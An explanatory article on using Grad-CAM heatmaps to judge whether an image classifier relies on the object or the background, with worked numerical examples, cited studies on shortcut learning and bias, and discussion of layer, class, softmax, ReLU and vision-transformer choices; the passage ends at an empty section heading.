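# Grad-CAM as a test of whether an image classifier uses the object or the background

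## What the test asks and what a result is taken to show

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, shows which regions of an image raised the score that a classifier gave to a class. It produces a coarse heatmap, usually overlaid on the photograph in colour. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Grad-CAM*, and researchers now use it routinely to check image classifiers. If the heat lies on the object, they take this as a sign that the classifier recognises the object. If the heat lies on the background, they suspect that the classifier has learned the background instead. Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization*, describe such maps as widely used for inspecting where a classifier appears to draw its evidence, and *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026)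 calls the broader family of class activation maps suitable for distinguishing object evidence from misleading cues.

### A classifier for doctors and nurses

Selvaraju and colleagues tried their method on a flawed model. They took VGG-16, a network already trained to sort photographs into the thousand ImageNet categories, and trained it further on just two, "doctor" and "nurse", using the top 250 results for each class from a popular image search engine. The model did well on held-out photographs from the same search but less well, at 82%, on a separate test set. According to the final version of *Grad-CAM*, that test set had the same mix of men and women in both professions.

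The maps for the model's predictions highlighted faces and hair. The errors also suggested that the model was relying on gender, since it labelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. The researchers then checked the search results and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Labelling every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would have been correct for about 85% of those photographs. On the balanced test set, the same rule would have been correct only about half the time, so a model that scored 82% there had learned a good deal besides gender.

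Selvaraju and colleagues then added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the model. Accuracy on the test images rose to 90%. In the examples they print, the region Grad-CAM highlighted moved from the face to the short sleeves for one nurse, and from the face and hair to the white coat and stethoscope for a doctor whom the biased model had labelled a nurse.

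The heatmaps led the researchers to suspect that gender mattered, but most of the evidence came from the gender skew in the errors, the counts of men and women in the training data, and above all the retraining, which changed the gender balance and removed nearly half of the mistakes. The paper shows heatmaps for a few example photographs, on which Selvaraju and colleagues drew boxes by hand to mark correct and incorrect focus.

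This case is also an odd one to cite in support of the object-or-background check, because the shortcut was on the person. Faces and hair are inside a doctor's outline, and so are sleeves, coats and stethoscopes. Someone who checked only whether the heat was on the object or the background would have passed both the biased model and the repaired one. The maps were informative because the people reading them already knew that hair has nothing to do with being a nurse.

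People reading a heatmap do not always know which features to suspect. In *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, Tong and Kagal (2020) trained a model to tell basketball players from volleyball players on data in which both gender and jersey colour were correlated with the sport. The heatmaps mostly highlighted jerseys and shorts. Tong and Kagal remark that most people would find nothing wrong with this unless they had specific reasons to suspect the colour.

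### From a photograph to a heatmap

VGG-16 is a convolutional network, which passes an image through a stack of layers. In a convolutional layer, small filters slide across the image. Each filter is a small grid of numbers set during training, and it responds strongly wherever the patch beneath it resembles its pattern. One filter's responses at every position form another grid, called a feature map or channel. The next layer applies its own filters to these feature maps, and so on through the stack. Filters in the early layers tend to respond to edges, blobs and simple textures, while those in the last convolutional layers can respond to whole parts of objects.

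The grids get coarser in later layers. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a feature map has only 14 by 14 cells, but the top left cell still corresponds to the top left of the photograph. The layers after that discard the spatial arrangement and compute one number per class, called the class score or logit. A last step converts the scores into probabilities, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

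Training adjusts the filters' numbers until the scores agree with the labels, and no programmer chooses what the filters respond to. They can respond to any pattern that helps predict the labels, whether or not a person would have picked it. It is therefore hard to tell from the numbers why a network gave a certain answer. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, presents heatmaps as a way around this problem, since they can be used to check whether a model got the right answer for the right reason.

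Such a heatmap is called a saliency map, a general term for any map meant to show which parts of an input mattered to a model's output. An older kind measures how much the class score would change if each pixel changed a little, and the results tend to be noisy. Grad-CAM instead adds together the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, giving more weight to those that push the class score up. This produces one value per cell, the heat, and software then stretches the grid of values to the size of the photograph.

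Each Grad-CAM map is for one class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues show that the map for "tiger cat" covers the cat while the map for "boxer" covers the dog. A map also shows only where the evidence is, not which feature the classifier used there. If a face is highlighted, the classifier could be using hair length, the jawline, a surgical cap or skin texture, and the map would look much the same.

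Many papers call these heatmaps "attention". *Attention IoU* (Serianni, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses "attention maps" to look for bias in image classifiers. The word is easily confused with the attention layers of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Those layers are part of the network's computation, and they update each element of a sequence with information from the whole sequence, as *Paying Attention to Activation Maps in Camera Pose Regression* (2021) explains. A Grad-CAM map is a form of what *Understanding More about Human and Machine Attention in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) classes as post-hoc attention, which is computed in post-processing. Computing the map doesn't change the classifier's answer, and the classifier doesn't need attention layers. VGG-16, for example, has none.

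### Shortcuts, and where they sit in the picture

People hope the test will catch shortcuts, which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In the paper's best-known example, training photographs mostly show cows on grass, so a network that learns to predict "cow" from grass goes wrong on a cow at the beach. In another, a classifier that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token in the image. Because some hospitals see far more pneumonia than others, this alone gave reasonably good predictions, but the classifier performed surprisingly poorly on scans from new hospitals.

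Ordinary testing does not expose such rules, and a toy experiment by Geirhos and colleagues shows why. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons, which were smaller, appeared in the other two corners. The network could therefore tell them apart in at least three ways, by shape, by location or by counting white pixels. All three rules also give the right answer on new images made the same way, so testing on those images cannot show which rule the network uses. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had relied on location.

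The doctor and nurse model also did well in validation because the validation photographs came from the same search engine as the training photographs and had the same surplus of male doctors. Testing for a shortcut properly requires images in which the shortcut does not match the label, and these can be expensive to collect or hard to think of. A large part of a heatmap's appeal is that it requires only the model and a photograph.

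Testing whether a classifier uses the object or the background can at best detect shortcuts that lie outside the object, such as the grass around a cow or metal tokens away from the lungs. Other shortcuts lie on the object itself. In the toy experiment, the white pixels that the network counts are part of the star. Texture is also on the object, and Geirhos and colleagues show that standard networks label a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. Some shortcuts, such as a bias in lighting or image quality, affect the whole picture. Tong and Kagal argue that people inspecting a heatmap would miss such a bias because they expect to find an object.

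### Four claims from one heatmap

Suppose that a classifier labels a photograph "cow", and that the Grad-CAM map for "cow" has most of its heat on the grass. People use a map like this to support any of the following claims, each of which needs more evidence than the one above it:

1. The heat lies on the background.
2. The score depended on the background.
3. The model will fail when the background changes.
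4. The model has no features for the object's shape.

The claim that the heat lies on the grass describes the map, and anyone with an outline of the cow can check this by adding up the heat inside and outside it. The only real difficulty is that the map's grid is coarse, so a cell at the edge of the cow covers both cow and grass.

To say that the score depended on the grass is to claim that the network would have given a different score if something else had replaced the grass. A heatmap supports this claim only if it is faithful, meaning that it marks the regions the network used. Authors often assume that it is. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes an experiment with an artificial patch planted in the training data. It applies Grad-CAM to an image of a sheep that the model had labelled a cow, and reports that the saliency maps "confirm" that the patch, more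 than the animal, drives the predictions. This conclusion is probably right, but the researchers had planted the patch themselves and knew what to expect.

*Feature salience* (2026) gives a reason to be less confident in a saliency map when nobody has planted anything. It trained models on images with watermarks that predicted the label, with watermarks that did not, or with no watermarks. It then applied a range of attribution methods, which include saliency maps, to watermarked images. Every method assigned high importance to the watermark for all three groups of models. The paper's preferred explanation is that bright or high-contrast features attract attribution by themselves. An unfamiliar watermark may still disturb a model's score, so the maps were not necessarily wrong in every case, but they did not show whether the model had learned to rely on watermarks.

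Even if the "cow" score depends on the grass, the model may still classify the image correctly without it, because the cow also contributes to the score and may contribute enough. The prediction fails only if the "cow" score drops below another class's score, and the map doesn't show how far it would drop without the grass.

Tong and Kagal measured a gap of this kind by repeating the doctor and nurse experiment and setting the amount of bias themselves. They trained five versions of a classifier on images that ranged from all male doctors and all female nurses to the reverse, with equal numbers of men and women in the middle version. For each version, they counted how many of 200 Grad-CAM maps had heat on the face, the head, the hair or gender-specific headwear.

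| Men : women among doctors (reversed for nurses) | Maps with heat on gendered features, of 200 | Accuracy gap between favoured and disfavoured groups, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1:0 | 38 | 19.4 |
| 3:1 | 40 | 3.7 |
| 1:1 | 32 | 2.0 |
| 1:3 | 36 | 9.2 |
| 0:1 | 38 | 25.9 |

The accuracy gap varies more than tenfold, while the number of suspicious maps hardly changes. A person who saw heat on a face could not have told whether gender affected the model's predictions a great deal or barely at all. It would have been just as easy to take a lack of heat as a sign that gender barely mattered, because about four in five maps from the two most biased versions had no significant heat on those features. The number of suspicious maps may have changed so little partly because Tong and Kagal froze the convolutional layers during training, so all five versions computed identical feature maps and could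 differ only in how the later layers combined them. Their conclusion that heat on the face "does not guarantee different predictions if gender is reversed" still holds for the models they tested.

Inferences about backgrounds can fail in both directions. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) lists ImageNet classes, including basketball and bearskin (the tall fur cap of ceremonial guards), that the background still activates in nearly 100% of cases after the researchers cover the object. Players and a court are enough to activate "basketball", so a map with heat on the court would be right about that model. But the experiment removes the ball and keeps the court, so it doesn't show how the model would respond to a ball on a kitchen table.

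Liang and colleagues report the opposite case, in which the heat falls on the object but the classifier still relies on the background. They built a set of pet photographs in which species and background were correlated during training, and trained a classifier with an extra objective that pushed its heatmap towards the animal. About 62% of the heat fell inside the animal's bounding box. Yet swapping the background changed 74% of the predictions, and with the background removed the classifier did no better than chance. A classifier can therefore depend on the background even when most of the heat is on the object, though this experiment does not show how often that happens in practice, because ordinary classifiers are not trained with this extra objective.

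The claim about shape goes furthest beyond what the map shows. *UNBOX* (2026), which reads Grad-CAM maps alongside other evidence, describes a daisy classifier as focusing on background vegetation "rather than flower morphology". That wording moves from a location in the image to a kind of feature, and it is easy to go on to conclude that the network has not learned the shape of a daisy. People make the same inference when they see heat scattered over an image that combines the shape of one class with the texture of another. But a map for "daisy" covers one class score on one photograph. The network may well have filters that respond to a ring of petals but make little difference here because the leaves are enough to produce a high score, or that matter mainly for some other flower. Heat squarely on the daisy would not prove that the network has learned its shape either, since petals have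 colour and texture as well as an outline. To show that a network lacks a feature, researchers have to search for it inside the network and fail to find it.

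## How a Grad-CAM map is computed

To compute a Grad-CAM map, a person needs a trained classifier and a photograph, and has to choose a class and a layer. The computation takes one pass forward through the network and part of a pass back:

1. Run the photograph through the network. Keep the feature maps of the chosen layer and the score of the chosen class.
2. Compute the gradient of that score with respect to each cell of each feature map. This is the rate at which the score would rise if the cell's value rose slightly and the rest of the layer stayed the same.
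3. Average the gradients over each feature map, which gives one weight per channel.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add up the results cell by cell.
5. Set negative values to zero. The function that does this is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU.
6. Stretch the grid to the size of the photograph, filling in the values between cells by interpolation.
7. Rescale the values to run from 0 to 1 and turn them into colours.

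Step 2 computes the gradients by backpropagation, as in training, but starts from one class score instead of the network's error and stops at the chosen layer instead of continuing to the first layer.

Selvaraju and colleagues write steps 3 to 5 as two formulas:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

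Here $y^c$ is the score for class $c$, $A^k$ is the feature map of channel $k$, and $A_{ij}^k$ is its value in row $i$ and column $j$. $Z$ is the number of cells in a feature map, and $\partial y^c/\partial A_{ij}^k$ is the gradient from step 2. $\alpha_k^c$ is the weight of channel $k$ for class $c$, and $L^c$ is the map.

Each channel has a single weight for the whole image, computed from the gradients. This weight scales the channel's feature map, which determines where the channel contributes to the heatmap.

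### An example with two channels

Suppose that a photograph has an animal in the top left corner and grass in the bottom right, and that a network labels it "cow". The last convolutional layer has two channels on a grid of two by two cells. Channel 1 responds to the animal and channel 2 to the grass:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

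Global average pooling follows this layer and replaces each feature map with the average of its cells. A linear final layer then multiplies each average by a weight and adds up the products. For "cow", the weights are 1 for channel 1 and 3 for channel 2.

| | Channel 1 (animal) | Channel 2 (grass) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the four cells | 1 | 0.5 |
| Final-layer weight for "cow" | 1 | 3 |
| Contribution to the score | 1 | 1.5 |
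| Gradient at every cell | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Grad-CAM channel weight | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The "cow" score is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. To see where the gradients come from, imagine raising any one cell of channel 1 by 1. The average of the four cells rises by 0.25, and the score rises by 0.25 times the final weight of 1. The same change in channel 2 raises the score by 0.25 times 3, or 0.75. All the cells of a channel have the same gradient, so averaging the gradients changes nothing. The map is

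$$L^{cow} = 0.25\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + 0.75\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The map's cells add up to 2.5, the class score. The animal accounts for 40% of the score and the grass for 60%, even though the animal filter responded twice as strongly as the grass filter. The grass has more heat because the final layer gives the grass channel three times the weight of the animal channel.

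Many final layers also add a constant, called a bias, to each class's score. The bias has no location in the image, so the heat adds up to the score minus the bias.

### Why Grad-CAM equals CAM in such networks

An older method, class activation mapping (CAM), needs no gradients. It takes the weights of the final layer and applies them to the feature maps directly:

$$\mathrm{CAM}^c = \sum_k w_k^c A^k$$

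where $w_k^c$ is the final-layer weight that connects channel $k$ to class $c$. In the example this gives 4 in the top left cell and 6 in the bottom right, which is the Grad-CAM map multiplied by four.

The two methods agree in this way for any network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer. Leaving out the bias, the class score in such a network is

$$y^c = \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k$$

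Each cell appears in this sum once, multiplied by $w_k^c/Z$, so that is its gradient. The average of $Z$ identical gradients is again $w_k^c/Z$, which means that $\alpha_k^c = w_k^c/Z$. The Grad-CAM map is therefore the CAM map divided by $Z$, with negative values set to zero. Dividing every cell by the same number makes no difference to the picture, because the rescaling in step 7 cancels it. (The main text of *Grad-CAM* gives the two sets of weights as equal, and its appendix adds the missing constant.)

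The heat before ReLU adds up to the score because the formula's sums over channels and cells can be taken in either order. Summing over channels first gives the heat of each cell, and adding up the cells then gives the score.

Many common networks have this structure, including ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets (Draelos and Carin, 2020, *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*). VGG-16 lacks it because it has several fully connected layers after its last feature maps. Grad-CAM works on the original VGG-16, but to use CAM, researchers had to replace those layers and retrain the network. In the comparison by Selvaraju and colleagues, these changes raised the classification error on ImageNet from 30.4% to 33.4%.

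In VGG-16, however, the gradient can differ from one cell to the next within a channel. Step 3 averages out those differences, so the heat may not add up to the score. Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own gradient instead.

### Which layer

Most people choose the last convolutional layer. Its filters respond to whole parts of objects, and in a network with global average pooling it is the layer for which the derivation above holds.

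Its drawback is a coarse grid. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) gives typical sizes of 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells for deep layers and 56 by 56 for shallow ones. Each cell of a 7 by 7 grid covers a square 32 pixels wide, which can include both a bird's head and much of the sky around it. Stretching the map to the size of the photograph by interpolation spreads the heat further. In the two-by-two example, the centre of the photograph gets the average of all four cells, 0.625, so heat appears halfway between the animal and the grass.

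Choosing a shallower layer gives a finer grid but usually a worse map. Selvaraju and colleagues computed maps for "tiger cat" at different depths of VGG-16 and an older network, AlexNet, and the shallower the layer, the worse the map marked the cat. Many classes share the edges and textures that shallower layers detect. In a 200-layer ResNet, the map changed little between most neighbouring layers but changed more at the layers that shrink the feature maps.

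For small or thin targets, the last layer may still be the wrong choice. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest that their 14 by 14 maps missed some bicycles because the frames were too thin for the grid. *Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector* (Imran, 2026) describes a more extreme case, in a network for detecting artificial signals in radio-telescope recordings. The signals were lines one or two frequency channels wide, but each cell of the last layer's 8 by 8 map covered 32 channels. Imran instead used an intermediate layer with a 16 by 16 map, which halved the width of each cell.

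*SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) argues that the choice of layers should depend on the size of the target relative to the grid. Existing methods mostly use the last layer by convention or combine maps from every layer, which can mix in redundant or off-target levels. It is safer to choose a layer before looking at the maps, because someone who tries five layers and keeps the most sensible-looking map will tend to find heat on the object.

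### Which class

Grad-CAM computes each map for one class, so a network with a thousand classes can produce a thousand maps of the same photograph. MMPretrain's *Class Activation Map (CAM) Visualization* documents an open-source toolkit that uses the predicted class unless the user names another. When the prediction is wrong, the map for the predicted class can look quite different from the map for the true class.

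Suppose that the animal in the example is really a horse, and that the final-layer weights for "horse" are 2 for the animal channel and −1 for the grass channel. The "horse" score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, which is less than 2.5, so the network wrongly answers "cow". The two maps before ReLU, and the difference between them, are as follows:

| | Animal cell | Grass cell | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map for "cow" (predicted) | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
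| Map for "horse" (true) | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| "Cow" minus "horse" | −1 | 2 | 1 |

After ReLU, all the heat in the map for "horse", the true class, is on the animal. Someone who looked only at this map would see nothing wrong, even though the classifier mistook the horse for a cow. The map for "cow", the predicted class, shows that the grass contributed most to the "cow" score, but 40% of the heat is on the animal. The difference between the two maps shows that the animal raised the "horse" score more than the "cow" score, and that only the grass put "cow" ahead.

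Grad-CAM can make this comparison between the prediction and a rival class without modification, because Selvaraju and colleagues allow $y^c$ to be any differentiable output. For example, one can apply it to the "cow" score minus the "horse" score. When they examined VGG-16's mistakes, Selvaraju and colleagues looked at the maps for both the predicted and the correct class.

Selvaraju and colleagues also altered a photograph of a cat and a dog imperceptibly, so that VGG-16 labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still marked the dog and the cat, although the network now gave each of those classes a probability below 10⁻¹⁵. They present this as robustness to adversarial noise. It also shows that a map for the true class may have little to do with the prediction, which is a reason not to judge a wrong prediction by that map.

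### Score or probability

Selvaraju and colleagues define Grad-CAM using the class score, before the softmax function converts scores into probabilities. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) reports that some implementations use the probability instead.

This changes what the map shows, because a class's probability depends on every other class's score as well as its own. If $p^c$ is the probability of class $c$, the gradient becomes

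$$\frac{\partial p^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} = p^c \sum_j p^j \left(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} - \frac{\partial y^j}{\partial A_{ij}^k}\right)$$

where the sum runs over all classes, with the class index $j$ in $p^j$ and $y^j$ separate from the column index in $A_{ij}^k$. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, derives the corresponding result for whole maps. A probability map, before ReLU, is a weighted sum of the differences between the class's own score map and the score maps of its rivals. The rivals that the network considers most likely count most.

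If "cow" and "horse" are the only classes in the example, their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. The probability map for "cow" is the bottom row of the table above multiplied by 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.2. This gives −0.2 for the animal and 0.4 for the grass. After ReLU, all the heat is on the grass, compared with 60% in the score map. Both maps are correct, but the score map includes evidence that "cow" shares with "horse", such as the presence of an animal, while the probability map shows what favoured "cow" over "horse".

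The choice therefore affects the object-or-background test, and researchers disagree on which is better. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), which tests whether attribution methods recover planted triggers, found that CAM-family methods tend to do better with probabilities. But the gradients of a probability shrink towards zero as the model becomes confident, because the formula multiplies every difference by the small probability of a rival class. Rescaling still stretches a tiny map to full colour, so a viewer cannot tell that there was almost no signal. Cai proposes a different target, meant to avoid the drawbacks of both. When comparing maps across models or papers, it matters most that they all use the same quantity.

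### Keeping or dropping negative values

A negative value before ReLU means that a region lowered the score. In the example, the grass lowered the "horse" score by 0.5. ReLU removes that value, so the heat adds up to 2 although the score was 1.5. A Grad-CAM map can therefore show which regions raised a class's score but not which ones lowered it.

Selvaraju and colleagues give two reasons for dropping the negative values. Regions with negative values are likely to belong to other classes in the image, and dropping them makes the maps better at locating objects. To test this, they drew a box around the largest hot region of each map and compared it with a box that people had drawn around the object. The error was 59.7% with ReLU and 75.0% without. But a map can do well on this test by highlighting the object even if the classifier didn't use the object. The result is therefore stronger evidence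 that ReLU helps locate objects than that it gives a better account of the classifier.

To recover the negative evidence, Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of the gradients before averaging them. The map then marks the regions whose removal would make the model more confident in the class. For "horse" in the example, the reversed map highlights only the grass. Another option is to skip ReLU and show positive and negative values in two colours.

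Grad-CAM applies ReLU after adding up the channels, so a channel that contributes 3 to a cell and another that contributes −3 cancel out, and the cell stays dark. LayerCAM, a variant that works cell by cell, sets negative gradients to zero before adding up the channels, so the same cell would show a heat of 3. Cai argues that with LayerCAM and several similar variants, the ability to locate an object is mistaken for the ability to explain a prediction.

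### Rescaling each image separately or all together

Most software rescales each map by itself, using its smallest and largest values:

$$L' = \frac{L - \min(L)}{\max(L) - \min(L)}$$

The map from the example becomes 0.67 for the animal, 1 for the grass and 0 elsewhere. If every value in the original map had been a hundred times smaller, the picture would look the same. Bright red therefore marks the highest value in this image's map and does not show how much the region added to the score.

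To compare heat between images, all the maps from one network can be divided by the largest value in the set. Weak maps then look weak, although a single very hot image can make the others hard to read. Imran needed a common scale to isolate the effect of a signal. He ran the detector on a clean recording and on the same recording with the signal added, then subtracted one map from the other. Rescaling each map separately first would have distorted the difference. A common scale is less useful for comparing two networks, because their scores may differ in size for reasons unrelated to the image.

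Subtracting the minimum can also change where the heat appears to be. Suppose a map has 3 in the top left cell and 2 in each of the other three, and the object fills the top left cell. The object share (the fraction of the heat inside the object's outline) is one third. After rescaling, the top left cell is 1 and the rest are 0, so the object share rises to 100%. It is therefore better to take measurements from the map before this step.

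Some maps have almost nothing to rescale. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) trained networks to recognise defect patterns on semiconductor wafers. Grad-CAM sometimes produced maps that were zero everywhere, mostly for wafers without a defect. To rule out a programming error, they checked that the gradients at the chosen layers of their two convolutional networks were not zero, and that they had used the predicted class's score rather than its probability. They concluded that the empty maps came from the networks themselves. This is quite possible, because a class can have the highest score without any positive values in its map if its bias is high or if the image lowers the other classes' scores even more.

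### Vision transformers

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the photograph into square patches and turns each into a list of numbers, called a token, instead of computing convolutional feature maps. ViT-B/16, a standard model, cuts a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid of patches, which gives 196 tokens. It then adds a class token, which does not correspond to any patch. A stack of encoder blocks passes information between the tokens through attention, and a final layer computes the class scores from the class token alone.

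To apply Grad-CAM, one has to arrange the tokens in a grid. The usual way is to discard the class token, lay out the other 196 tokens in the order of their patches, and treat the first number of every token as channel 1, the second as channel 2, and so on. The formulas then work as before. The layout depends on the model. *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace Image Classification Models* describes a transformer with 145 tokens, which form a 12 by 12 grid without the class token. Some models have a second extra token to remove.

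A person who follows the convention for convolutional networks and takes the output of the last block will get a blank map. If $x_{class}$ is the class token as it leaves the last block, then the score, leaving out the bias and any final normalisation of the token, is

$$y^c = w^c \cdot x_{class}$$

where $w^c$ is the list of final-layer weights for class $c$. The patch tokens do not appear in this formula. Changing them at this point would not change the score, so their gradients are all zero, and so are the channel weights and the map. This happens for every photograph and says nothing about what the model has learned.

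The solution is to use the tokens from an earlier point in the network. MMPretrain warns against using the output of the last attention block in such models, and its ViT example uses the normalisation step at the start of that block instead. At that point the patch tokens still influence the class token through the block's attention, so their gradients are not zero.

This problem can look like a weakness of Grad-CAM itself. Jia and colleagues also applied Grad-CAM to a small ViT and print a blank map, which they describe as expected for a network that is not convolutional. When they erased pixels in order of heat, the model's confidence fell no faster than when they erased pixels at random. But they targeted the last encoder layer, where zero gradients would produce this result, so the experiment does not show how Grad-CAM would have performed one step earlier.

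Some transformers, such as the Swin Transformer, avoid the problem. Swin averages its final grid of tokens before computing the scores, so all of these tokens affect the prediction, and Grad-CAM can use the last stage much as it uses the last convolutional layer of a ResNet. However, the grid shrinks from stage to stage and can become very coarse. On the wafer images, which were 64 by 64 pixels, the final grid had only two by two cells.

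Even where the map is not blank, a ViT leaves more choices open than a convolutional network does. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, list six places within an encoder block where one could read the values for the map, and two ways to weight the channels, by averaging the gradients of the patch tokens or by taking the gradient of the class token. Using the class token's gradient gives a colourful map even at the output of the last block, but the patch tokens there have no effect on the score, so the map cannot show which of them the model used.

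ViT-B/16 has 144 possible Grad-CAM maps for one class and one photograph, given twelve blocks, six places in each block and two weightings. Wall and colleagues computed them for a picture of a soft-coated wheaten terrier that the model had labelled correctly. Some maps highlighted the dog, others highlighted the surroundings, and some looked almost like inverted versions of the maps that highlighted the dog. Maps from the middle blocks often looked more plausible than those from the last block. Attention may be part of the reason, because it mixes information between patches in every block, so a token deep in the network no longer describes only its own patch.

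On a transformer, the same prediction can pass or fail the object-or-background test depending on settings that papers often don't report. Wall and colleagues reviewed 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to vision transformers. They found that 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, and that most did not fully explain how they had adapted the method.

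## Whether the map shows what the network used

Researchers often present Grad-CAM maps as evidence that a model ignores the background. Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (*AgroVisNet*, 2026) trained a small network to recognise diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd, and concluded from its maps that the predictions rest on diseased parts of the leaf and not on background cues. This follows only if the maps are faithful, meaning that the highlighted regions are the ones the network used to compute the score. Even when it works as designed, Grad-CAM can highlight a region that had no effect on the score.

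### Heat on a cell that the score ignores

Draelos and Carin traced one such fault to the step that averages the gradients over each feature map. Suppose that the last convolutional layer has a single channel, and that the final layer gives each cell its own weight instead of pooling the cells first:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix} \qquad w = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The class score is 2 × 2 = 4, and all of it comes from the top left cell. The bottom right cell has a weight of zero, so the score would be 4 whatever value that cell had. The gradient at each cell is the cell's weight. Grad-CAM averages 2, 0, 0 and 0 to get a channel weight of 0.5, and the map is

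$$L^{Grad\text{-}CAM} = 0.5\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Half of the heat lies on the bottom right cell, which has no effect on the score. If the top left cell covers an animal and the bottom right cell covers grass, a person reading this map would think that the grass mattered as much as the animal. If the positions are reversed, the network relies entirely on the grass, but the reader would think that the animal mattered just as much.

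Averaging can also hide a change of sign. If the final weights are 3 for the top left cell and −1 for the bottom right, the score is still 3 × 2 − 1 × 2 = 4 and the average gradient is still 0.5. Grad-CAM therefore produces the same map, even though the bottom right cell now lowers the score by 2.

Draelos and Carin's HiResCAM skips the averaging and uses each cell's own gradient:

$$H_{ij}^c = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}\, A_{ij}^k$$

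For the two sets of weights in the example, this gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \begin{pmatrix}6&0\\0&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

Both maps add up to the score of 4, and both are right about the bottom right cell.

HiResCAM comes with a guarantee for any network that has exactly one fully connected layer after its last convolutional layer, provided that the map uses that last convolutional layer. In such a network the class score is

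$$y^c = b^c + \sum_k\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}^{c,k} A_{ij}^k$$

where $b^c$ is the bias and $w_{ij}^{c,k}$ is the weight that connects one cell of channel $k$ to class $c$. The gradient at a cell is its weight, so HiResCAM multiplies exactly the numbers that the network multiplied. A cell with a heat of 4 raised the score by 4. If the network has several fully connected layers, or if the map uses an earlier layer, the score is no longer a simple sum over cells and the proof does not apply. VGG-16 has three fully connected layers, so neither method has a guarantee there.

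To see how much the averaging matters on photographs, Draelos and Carin built versions of two standard networks, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, that end in one fully connected layer without pooling. They trained both on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs of 20 kinds of object. Grad-CAM's maps differed from the exact contributions for every kind of object in both networks. They then showed crowd workers pairs of maps, one from Grad-CAM and one from HiResCAM, for 250 combinations of image and class, without saying which was which. For most classes, the workers judged Grad-CAM's highlighted areas to be larger, smoother and more focused on the named object. For sofas, they found Grad-CAM more focused 80% of the time and HiResCAM 13%.

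This bias is a problem for the object-or-background test because the less accurate map tends to make the classifier look as if it uses the object. Grad-CAM can also wrongly suggest that the classifier uses the background. For two lung abnormalities on chest CT scans, Draelos and Carin show Grad-CAM maps that highlight the heart and body wall, while HiResCAM maps of the same model and scans highlight the lungs.

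### Where the two methods agree

Global average pooling gives every cell of a channel the same gradient. In networks where Grad-CAM equals CAM, such as an ordinary ResNet-50, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM therefore produce the same map at the last convolutional layer, and the averaging fault cannot occur there. It can occur in VGG-16, and at shallower layers of a ResNet, which someone might choose for their finer grid.

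The two methods agree only when the pooling directly follows the chosen layer. EfficientNets also end in global average pooling, but *SVD-Fusion CAM* took the networks' feature maps from before the last activation function, and the two methods gave different results there.

Whether the map is exact also depends on the type of pooling. Global max pooling passes on only the largest cell of each channel, so every other cell has a gradient of zero. Grad-CAM still weights the whole feature map by the channel's average gradient, so it highlights every cell where the filter responded, including those with zero gradient. Mandal and colleagues describe their network as having a "dual-pooling" head, so whether its maps are exact does not follow from an argument that covers only global average pooling.

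Grad-CAM results for one architecture may not carry over to another. In *Seeing Isn't Always Believing*, Panboonyuen (2026) compared five networks trained on CT scans for lung cancer. Grad-CAM marked the tumour regions well in most of the convolutional networks, but its fidelity was much worse for a vision transformer. Panboonyuen attributes this to the way attention mixes distant parts of the image. Reading the tokens at the wrong point in a transformer can also ruin its map, so it is hard to tell whether the method or its settings caused the poor result.

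### A network cut off from the bottom of the image

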